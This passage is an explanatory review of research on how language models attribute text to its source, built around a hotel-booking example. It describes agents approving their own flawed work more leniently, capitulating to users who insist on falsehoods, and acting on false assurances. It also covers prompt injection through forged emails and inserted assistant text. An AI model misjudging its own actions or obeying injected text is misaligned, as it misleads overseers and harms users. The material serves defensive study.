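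TV is the total variation distance between two probability distributions. Here, one distribution covers the texts the system might read when the hotel wrote the email, and the other covers the texts it might read when the swindler did. For any yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it includes a reservation number, the answer may be yes more often under one distribution than the other. The total variation distance is the largest difference in how often the answer is yes that any question can produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some question separates them perfectly.

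The proof is short. Let g(t) be the probability that the system accepts when it reads text t. The system sees nothing except t, so g(t) is the same whoever wrote the email. The gap between the two acceptance rates is then a sum over all possible texts:

> gap = Σ g(t) × ( P(t, if genuine) − P(t, if forged) )

Since g(t) is always between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the system accepts every text that is more likely to be genuine and refuses every text that is more likely to be forged. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so no system can do better. A system that follows this rule reaches the bound, but building it would require knowing both distributions, including how the swindler writes.

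The distance between the two distributions is 0, meaning they are identical, if the swindler copies the hotel's format exactly, the account number looks as plausible as the real one, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the email. A system that accepts 90% of genuine account numbers will then accept 90% of forged ones, and one that refuses every forgery will also refuse every genuine request. A better summarizing prompt or a more capable model wouldn't help, because it would still be working from the same text.

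If the total variation distance between genuine and forged records is 0.3, a system that accepts 90% of genuine records must accept at least 60% of forged ones, because the gap can't exceed 30 percentage points. For example, suppose that 90% of genuine emails and 60% of forged ones include the reservation number, and that they are otherwise alike. A system that requires the number reaches this bound. But if it has to accept 99% of genuine emails, it must also accept nine in ten of those without the number, and it will then accept 96% of forgeries, compared with the bound's minimum of 69%. The real trade-off can therefore be much worse than the bound.

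The theorem covers forged data better than it covers obvious commands. An email that orders the assistant to ignore the traveller and send money has no genuine counterpart, so the distance is large and a careful model could flag it. A line that only gives an account number does have a genuine counterpart. This matches Fei and colleagues' finding that recent models usually marked injected instructions in their summaries but rarely marked injected data.

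### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The main assumption is that the words themselves are the only evidence in the system's input of who wrote them. Before compaction, role tags partly break this assumption, but they don't distinguish a genuine document from a forged one if both arrive through the same tool. After compaction, the summary may contain words from all of these sources under the user tag.

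The theorem doesn't specify how large the distance is in practice, which depends on the attacker's skill and on how predictable genuine records are. It also limits only the gap between the two acceptance rates, so a system can always be safe by refusing both kinds of record and asking the user. The theorem no longer applies once the system has evidence about the source from outside the text, such as a valid digital signature from the hotel. Fei and colleagues also report a related proof by Louck (2026) that no defense based on a memory's content or lineage is sound if an agent's own summarizing can disguise an untrusted origin. A system therefore has to attach the origin when it first writes the memory.

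One remedy is to authenticate each user message on arrival and carry it through compaction unchanged. If the traveller typed the hotel's account number, the system can then rely on that number as the traveller's choice. But if the traveller wrote "pay the deposit to the account in their email", authentication proves only that the traveller wrote this sentence. The email's text is unauthenticated whether the hotel or the swindler sent it, so the two cases are no easier to tell apart than before, and Fei and colleagues prove that the same bound applies. To do better, the system would also have to authenticate the email's source.

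Pasted text is even harder to handle, because Fei and colleagues count anything users paste into their messages as the users' words. A system that authenticated the traveller's whole message about the flight would also certify the hotel's pasted request as the traveller's words.

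## Experiments on whether models can tell who said what

The theorem about forged emails limits what any system could infer from text alone, but it doesn't show how well existing models do in the easier case where they have the whole transcript with its role tags. In the Lisbon conversation, the assistant would have to recognize that it made up the 12th and that the traveller gave the 16th. Users of deployed assistants have complained about such mix-ups, and several research groups have tested for them in controlled experiments.

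Psychologists have studied the same ability in people for decades. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described reality monitoring, which is deciding whether a remembered event was perceived or imagined. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay reviewed source monitoring in 1993, the broader ability to judge where a memory came from, such as which friend told a story. In their account, people infer the source from the qualities of the memory. A memory of something they saw or heard usually has more sensory detail, while a memory of something they imagined has more traces of the thinking that produced it. The inference often goes wrong. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) point out in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that people in tests with word pairs tend to remember words they only imagined as words they saw.

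### The word-pair experiment

Ranjan and colleagues gave a test of this type to four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and to Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with a second. The model then had to judge whether it had been given the second word or had generated it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

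In the first experiment, the question about the source came immediately. In the second, the model went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. This delay consisted only of more text in the same conversation, so a model could in principle look back at the earlier pairs, which a person taking the test can't do. But the researchers left each model's length limit at the default of the program that ran it. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the early pairs would have dropped out of the model's input, and the model could only have guessed their sources.

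| When the model had to name the source | Correct for supplied words | Correct for self-generated words |
|---|---|---|
| At once | varied by model | 100% |
| After the delay, all conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% |
| After the delay, without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| After the delay, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

A model that always claimed the word as its own would also score 100% on self-generated words, so the perfect score is only limited evidence that models can tell who said what. Most of the models did tend to claim words as their own when asked immediately. After the delay, this tendency reversed. Without feedback, the models tended to credit their own words to the user, and their average score across the two kinds of word was only about 57%, when guessing would give 50%. One version of Gemma 3 credited all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. An assistant with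 this tendency would attribute the invented deadline to the traveller.

To separate skill from leaning, the researchers used a standard measure called d′:

> d′ = z(share of its own words that the model calls its own) − z(share of supplied words that the model calls its own)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that claims words as its own equally often, whether or not it supplied them, has a d′ of zero. Without feedback, most of the models were close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty. A judge with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 84% of the time. The averages in the table therefore combine one fairly good model with several that performed close to chance.

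Each trial after the first began with feedback on whether the model's last answer was right. This removed the leaning toward the user, but the average across both kinds of word stayed at about 57%. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.3 after ten pairs, while the smallest standard Gemma model fell to about −0.95, meaning it could distinguish the sources to some extent but reversed the answers.

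Feedback also multiplied the odds of a misreading by 3.7. A model misread a word if it was supposed to copy a supplied word and wrote a different one. Misreadings make the question about the source ambiguous. If the user supplied "nurse" and the model wrote "hospital", the model has some reason to say that it made the word up. In the first experiment, misreadings were the best predictor of wrong answers about supplied words. With all the questions in one message, the smallest standard Gemma model misread 91 of 144 words but correctly identified the source of the 53 it had copied properly. With the questions in separate messages, it misread only 15 but was right about the source of just over half of the rest. After the delay, the models did not perform well even on supplied words they had copied properly. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 79% of these words and 68% of those they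 had misread.

In the delayed test, asking the model how confident it was wouldn't have helped a memory writer deal with uncertain sources. Within a conversation, average confidence for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

Word lists are very different from a conversation about a hotel booking. A single word gives almost no indication of its source, whereas only the traveller would write "sorry, the flight is on the 16th". On the other hand, a real transcript also contains documents, tool results and other people's messages, and this test had only two sources. The models are also older and mid-sized, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants most people now use.

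### Newer models and replies they didn't write

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with several UK AISI researchers, tested whether newer models notice when someone else has inserted text under the assistant tag. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

For the main test, the researchers collected harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings of the question. They then inserted text under the assistant tag arguing for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never attributed its own text to somebody else. With the most helpful prompt, it recognized 95% of the insertions in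 its reasoning.

Recognizing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. In 28% of cases where the inserted text was the beginning of its answer, Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the text and then correctly said that it wasn't its own. When the insertion was a whole earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference but still claimed the turn as its own, also in 28% of cases. The style of the inserted text mattered most for whether the model recognized it, and a conflict with the model's preferences mattered most for whether it changed course.

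In longer transcripts, the models relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all of the work, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags.

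Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison, in which 14 models examined the same conversations with either the original assistant turn or a replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. An application that relied on this ability would have to ask about replaced turns explicitly.

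Developers have since replaced these models. No comparable test of current frontier models appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether they do better.

### Measuring roles inside the model

These tests don't show how much the role tags affect a model's internal processing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measures this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token).

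Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe of this kind. Text under the user tag usually sounds like a user, so the probe could learn the style and ignore the tag. The researchers instead took neutral passages from the web and put each one inside five different tags, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so only the effect of the tag could help the probe. Random filler text kept the passage's position from giving the answer away. For each token, the probe then calculates the probability of each role:

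> P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the token's list of activations, w_r and b_r are numbers the probe learned for role r, and the sum is over all roles. The probability for the user role is the token's "Userness", and scores for the other roles are defined the same way.

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. After they deleted every tag, it still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. They had trained the probe only to detect the effect of tags on neutral text, without using any conversations. The writing style apparently changes the activations in much the same way as the tag does.

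The same pattern appeared in 200 conversations across four models. The table covers text written by real users, first under the correct tag and then with the whole conversation under a tool tag.

| Model | "User" score under the user tag | "User" score under the tool tag | "Tool" score under the tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
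| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tag determined the role, the middle column would be close to zero. The tag does have some effect, since it lowers the "user" score by 3 to 12 points, but the style clearly outweighs it. Text in an assistant's style was even less sensitive to the tag and still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text when it was under the tool tag. In the Lisbon example, suppose the booking tool returned a guest's note that read like a chat message. Inside these models, the note would probably look more like something from the traveller than like a tool result. (Whether a model would obey a command in such a note is a separate question.)

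A high "user" score doesn't prove that the model has lost the information in the tag. The probe looks for one pattern in the activations, and the model could store the tag elsewhere. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent more than surface form. The researchers presented 60 pieces of content either as an instruction or as data, with and without quotation marks, in six sets of wordings. In two small models, a probe could distinguish instructions from data with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the usual link between quotation marks and data was reversed. A classifier that used only visible features of the text did no better than chance. But the paper's example of an instruction begins "Execute this request", so the wording indicates what the text is for. A model could do well on this test and still be unable to tell whether a request came from the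 user or from a web page.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the model's internal states for instructions and for user text was largest at layer 8 and shrank in layers closer to the output. So a probe may find a distinction partway through the model that has less influence on what the model writes.

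### Models as judges of their own work

The turn in which a text appears can still affect what a model does with it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate computer code and other actions under three conditions:

- In the **baseline**, the work appeared in a user message in a new conversation.
- In the **previous-turn** condition, the work appeared as the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
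- In the **same-turn** condition, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

The models tended to rate the same work more leniently when it appeared as their own. For code, the researchers could check the ratings by running tests. In the baseline, the ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. An AUROC of 0.99 means that the ratings would put a randomly chosen pair of working and failing code samples in the wrong order about 1% of the time, compared with 11% for an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC fell mainly because the models gave higher ratings to their failed code.

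The effect was larger in some other settings. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve code with security flaws when the code appeared as its own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason made no consistent difference.

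The bias mostly disappeared when a different model had written the code. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when that code appeared in the assistant's turn. Standard tests of automated reviewers often use a fixed set of examples written by someone else, so they could miss the bias completely. The bias also isn't universal. When the ten models rated essays they hadn't written, seven were stricter if the essay appeared as their own.

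Telling models who wrote a piece of code had little effect on how they rated it. Khullar and colleagues told the models that they had written the code, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This suggests that writing "the assistant guessed this" beside a statement in a memory system may not make a model treat it more carefully. But the experiment measured ratings of code, so a label on a stored fact such as a date might work better.

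The researchers recommend moving the work to a new conversation before asking for a judgment. For the Lisbon booking, the harness could prompt a model in a fresh context to check whether the hotel offers free cancellation until the 12th. The answer would probably be more critical, but the new context would not show who had made the claim, so the harness would need to record the source and reattach it afterwards.

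The baseline differs from the other conditions in more than the tag, since a new conversation also removes everything that came before. The tasks were also fairly simple, and the study didn't include long sessions or compacted transcripts.

### What behavioral tests and probes can show

A behavioral test measures whether a model gives the right answer under certain conditions, which matters most to someone deploying it, but doesn't show what the answer is based on. Claude Opus 4.5 could correctly say it didn't write a message because of a hidden formatting tag, and then fail once someone cleaned up the formatting. Poor results are also ambiguous, because the model may lack the information or may have it and fail to use it.

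Probes can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compare five ways of reading models' internal states. They warn that these methods measure different properties, and that a model can register a problem internally and still act on it.

A stronger method is to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used this method to study how models recognize their own writing. They first measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token:

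> H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every possible next token v, and H is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. The researchers had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's uncertainty was lower on its own answers. The assistant tag lowered uncertainty further. The effect grew with model size and was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

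G. and Lindsey tested whether a model uses this signal when someone asks whether it wrote a text. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and then started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that someone else had written the beginning. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis. The model now reported that the beginning was its own, even if they made the replacement after it had finished the answer. The part of this change related to entropy and surprise had no effect on the report. The model apparently compared the answer with what it had intended to say and didn't use the signal from its own uncertainty. A model's answer about who wrote something may therefore draw on only some of the evidence it has. G. and Lindsey note that all their models are well behind the frontier.

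The role probes suggest that tags have little effect, while the self-attribution experiment found large differences between turns. These results are compatible because the experiments combined style and position differently. The probe study put text under a tag that didn't match its style, and the probe results mostly followed the style. In the self-attribution experiment, the effect was strongest when a model's own writing appeared in its own turn, so style and position matched. A direct test would run role probes on a conversation and also ask the model who said each thing. None of these studies does that, so we don't know whether a model would attribute text to the user when the probes classify it as the user's.

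## Experiments on errors and corrections left in the conversation

When the traveller corrects the flight date, the 14th stays in the transcript above the correction. A language model calculates the probability of each new token from all the tokens before it:

> P(reply) = Π P(token t | transcript, earlier tokens of the reply)

The symbol Π means the probabilities for all the tokens are multiplied together. The wrong date is still part of the transcript on the right-hand side, so it can influence every later reply. The correction can only change what the model does with the date. The same is true of the invented deadline of the 12th. Models learn from text in which earlier statements are usually a good guide to later ones, so it wouldn't be surprising if a wrong statement kept some of its influence.

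### The model's own errors

In an early experiment, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, and they were usually wrong. GPT-4 got 17% right. It then defended its wrong answers with false claims, for example that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). When the researchers asked about these claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The paper uses the term "snowballing" for a model making a second error to stay consistent with its first.

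The prime number results could also come from a habit of answering "no". A model with that habit would deny that 9,677 is prime and later deny that 13 divides it. This can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong first answer was "yes". Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately.

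Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors cause new ones over many turns. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers planted earlier replies with a chosen number of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a drop in accuracy meant the model was making new mistakes.

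With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of the earlier replies were wrong. The researchers suggest that training for correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue the existing pattern. They also found that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning.

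Reasoning didn't help in more ordinary conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when models received the whole instruction at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message reduced scores by only 5%, so most of the drop came from spreading the instruction over several turns. The models' best attempts were 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The scores of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, fell about as much as the others'.

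Laban and colleagues think models guess missing details, try to give a full answer too early and then rely on that answer. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions. The assistant in the Lisbon example similarly gave a cancellation deadline before looking one up.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the assistant's replies contribute to this loss by replaying conversations of the same type with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, they rose by 6.9 points, or 6.8 when the researchers repeated the placeholder to match the original length, so the benefit didn't come from shorter text.

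This suggests that the model's own replies explain a fairly small part of the loss. The experiment could underestimate their effect, though, because the user's messages responded to the original replies and may not make sense after placeholders. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss mainly to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands.

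Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is spread over several turns. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 414 benchmark tasks in one message and over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 93% to 63%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 95% to 61%. On programming tasks, they lost only 3 and 9 points respectively. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with planted errors on the newest models, so we don't know whether they are as resistant as the Qwen3 reasoning models were.

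### Right corrections that don't last and wrong ones that do

When a user corrects a model, the model can fail by returning to the old version later in the conversation or by accepting a correction that is wrong. Training a model to defer to users would probably reduce the first failure and increase the second, so researchers have to measure them separately.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark mainly measures the first. Partway through a conversation, the user suggests changing one detail of the task, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accepts or rejects the change. The user then gives the remaining details, and the researchers score the final answer. For comparison, they also ran the same conversations with no interruption, and with two questions that clarify the detail without proposing a change. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. The figures for individual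 models combine the paper's results for tool use, code, databases and math.

| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% | 93.0% | 95.4% | 73.7% |
| Several turns, no interruption | 55.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% | 34.3% |
| Several turns, with clarification | 51.0% | 60.9% | 54.1% | 31.9% |
| Several turns, change accepted | 49.9% | 59.7% | 62.1% | 25.8% |
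| Several turns, change rejected | 47.4% | 53.9% | 58.2% | 23.9% |

On average, accuracy was 5.6 points lower when the user accepted a change than in an uninterrupted conversation. But clarifying the detail without changing it reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, so only about 1 point of the loss is specific to the change. Claude Sonnet 5 lost no accuracy when the user accepted a change. Small differences between models could be due to chance, since there were only 414 tasks.

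Rejected changes did more harm, although the task was the same as if the user had never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues looked at answers that were right in the uninterrupted conversation but wrong after the change. The rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the errors that followed a rejected change, and the old requirement appeared in 31% of those that followed an accepted change. In another test of four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting changes lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification. So if the traveller considers moving the hotel booking to the 15th and decides against it, the 15th could still appear in the assistant's plan.

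Later conversation can also weaken a correction. After the user had accepted a change, four rounds of clarification reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points. The researchers scored only the final answer, so their results don't show how often a model acknowledged the change and then dropped it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found substantial losses across model families when users revised or redirected a task midway.

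There is less evidence on whether models give in to users who insist on something false. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) gives an example, though it was found by searching for such failures and so doesn't show how common they are. Qwen3-8B correctly answers that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The user, played by another model trained to provoke this kind of failure, angrily claims to have checked the official website and found that Alexander Zverev won. Qwen3-8B apologizes, agrees, and makes up a score for the final.

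*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) measures both new errors and corrections by sorting answers by whether they were right before the user objected. On questions with no valid answer, an objection turned 10–14% of the GPT model's correct responses into wrong ones. When Claude had answered an ordinary question incorrectly, it usually kept its answer. It corrected itself in 12–24% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in 20–29%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has found its mistake.

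The user's tone also matters. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models user messages that included a plausible but wrong suggestion about which tool to use. The models followed it in 36% of cases when the user sounded confident and 28% when the user sounded unsure. Some models still completed the task after running the unnecessary tool, so a test that checked only the outcome would have missed the mistake.

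### When a user and a tool disagree

Waqas and colleagues also put wrong suggestions into tool output as a policy note, and the models followed these in 28% of cases. They followed a confident user more often overall, but this varied by model. Qwen3 32B followed the tool in 41% of cases and a confident user in 35%, while Watt Tool 70B followed the tool in 32% and the user in 48%. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers tested the tool notes on a narrower set of steps. A policy note also differs from a factual result such as a check-in date.

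Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested factual conflicts in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In one set of tasks, a user asks an agent to delete a folder or deactivate an account and gives a reason why this is safe, such as "It is empty." The tool's record either matches the claim or contradicts it, for example by showing one item in the folder. The figures below cover 27 earlier agents that reliably carried out the request when the claim was true.

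| What the user says | Agent acts when the folder is empty | Agent acts when the record shows an item |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the deletion | 83% | 67% |
| Asks for the deletion and says the folder is empty | 95% | 28% |

A false assurance made agents much less willing to delete the folder, apparently because it gave them something to check against the record. The difference between the two columns grew from 16 to 67 points. This is a better sign of good judgment than a low deletion rate, which an agent could achieve by refusing every request.

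A false claim about a different record had the opposite effect. In one test, the user asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and the search displayed one reservation but noted that two matched. The 18 agents that reliably cancelled when only one reservation existed cancelled in 65% of these runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one. When the search displayed both reservations, the rates fell to 24% without the user's claim and 33% with it. The agents seem to have checked claims about records they could see and believed the user about records they couldn't.

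The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. When the search mentioned the second reservation, they always opened it and never cancelled the first one without asking. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they cancelled that reservation in 93–100% of runs. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about a fifth of conversations. In tests with earlier models, requiring the customer's street before the lookup returned an account prevented this error and had almost no effect on how many tasks the models completed.

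Models can also miss plainly visible conflicts. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with simulated customers, some of whom gave an email address that matched an account but a name that didn't. The model had to point out the mismatch before revealing or changing anything. Success rates ranged from 12% for gpt-oss-120b to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results may be worse than the folder results because the name is given in passing, whereas "It is empty" is an explicit reason for the request.

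The record was right in both Zhao and colleagues' folder tasks and Lyu and colleagues' shop tasks, so models that trusted tools blindly would have done well. Other studies test what happens when the tool is wrong. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave GPT-based agents plausible but false tool outputs on 118 data-analysis tasks, and success fell by 26–39 points. Retrying helped if the error occurred only once, but if the tool kept returning false data, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a false result in their reasoning, and even mentioned the correct value, but gave the user the false one without a warning. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that consistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback.

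Models sometimes ignore correct tool results too, particularly when they have a plausible answer of their own. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), the median model ignored 12% of tool results in finance, where it may remember an old share price, but less than 1% in cybersecurity. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined math errors by four models on four sets of problems. For each model on each set, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool output.

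None of these experiments tests a case where the user makes a true claim that contradicts a false tool result, as when the traveller phoned the hotel yesterday to move the booking but the tool still returns the 14th. The folder experiment suggests that a model would probably trust the tool, but the researchers only tested cases where trusting the tool was right. A fair test would need four versions of each task, one for each combination of the user and the tool being right or wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

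### Deleting, marking or starting again

A wrong statement left in a conversation can keep influencing a model. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors on models without reasoning, while asking the models to check their own answers only partly worked. However, removing all earlier turns also removes any useful information in them.

In their replay experiment, Li and colleagues therefore also replaced assistant replies one at a time. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the complete instruction. Replacing at least one reply improved the result in 64% of them, and on tasks with a right or wrong answer, a single replacement turned failure into success in 48% of conversations. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements could be luck. Most replacements had no effect,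 and the researchers found the helpful ones by testing all of them against a known answer, which a real assistant doesn't have. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing conversations, notes that models have trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

If the harness deletes the invented deadline of the 12th, the assistant's input will no longer show that it gave the traveller this date and needs to correct it. A later message such as "so I still have until the date you mentioned?" would also refer to a date missing from the input. The harness could preserve the evidence by keeping the full transcript in its own records and removing the error only from the model's input, but the assistant would still need a note of what it had told the traveller.

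Marking the statement as withdrawn keeps this history, but the wrong text remains in the input. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues also put the proposed change and the user's decision into a single message with the rest of the task. Compared with stating the final task directly, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and a rejected one by 7.5 points, averaged over eight models. The newer models again did better. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, an accepted change made no meaningful difference, while a rejected one lowered accuracy by about 6 and 2 points, respectively. The marks in this test were the user's own words about a requirement, so a label such as "the assistant withdrew this claim" might work better or worse.

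Developers can also train models to handle such marks. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to give the same answers after a full conversation as after a clean statement of the final task. This raised accuracy by 11 points on average, compared with 7 points for ordinary fine-tuning. But the method worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning after rejected changes, and it requires access to the model's weights.

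The third option is to start a new conversation with a clean restatement of what the user wants. Laban and colleagues' results show why it matters whether the old conversation remains. They tested two models on four of their tasks, with these average scores:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the details in one message, with no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
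| Details over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Details over several turns, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Details over several turns, with all earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message contains the same details in the first and third rows, but the third row is 14–18 points lower, apparently because the old conversation is still above that message. Restating everything at the end of a long conversation therefore helps, but starting afresh helps more. It isn't clear how large this gap would be in current models.

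Restarting takes the most work because someone has to write the restatement. If the user writes it, they must remember every detail. If a model writes it, the restatement could contain the same kinds of mistakes as the Lisbon summary, and the new conversation would not include the original statements to check it against.

A fresh start also can't repair an error that didn't come from the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) examines 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking the original question in a new chat corrected none of them, and asking repeatedly in the same chat corrected only three by the tenth turn. When the model was allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had been getting right. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75–95% of the errors, depending on the wording. If the assistant in the Lisbon example restarts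 with only the traveller's corrected dates, it might make up another cancellation deadline, so the restatement should also include the booking tool's recorded answer.

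## Experiments on instructions inside quoted text

Developers train chat models to carry out instructions, and most instructions in a user message come from the user. The hotel's line, "reply to confirm the non-refundable rate", is an exception that the assistant has to recognize. It can't do so from the wording alone, because the traveller could have typed the same words as a request. Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence and mentioning it, and writers usually have to mark the difference outside the sentence, for example with quotation marks. The traveller introduced the email only with "Also got this from the hotel", which doesn't show what they want done about it.

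*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to one that database developers had when their programs inserted users' text into commands and the database executed part of the text. The developers solved it by sending the command first, with a gap in it, so that the database treats whatever fills the gap as data. A language model's input has no such gap, so the paper's remedy is to train the model to rank its sources.

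A fixed separation between instructions and data would be difficult in any case, because the same text can be either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an outsider's email asking when a company will release its next model. An assistant asked to summarise new emails only has to report the question, but one asked to respond to them has to reply, and a company rule against sharing project details then becomes relevant. Similarly, the hotel's line is content if the traveller asks what the hotel wants, but an instruction if the traveller says "please do what they ask".

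### The first instruction-hierarchy training

Most later work starts from Wallace and colleagues' method, which OpenAI published in 2024. The method ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs. The ranking applies only to instructions, so it doesn't determine what the model should believe.

The researchers then generated two kinds of training examples. In the first, the instructions at different levels were compatible. A model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, which the researchers put at different levels. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. This taught it to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones.

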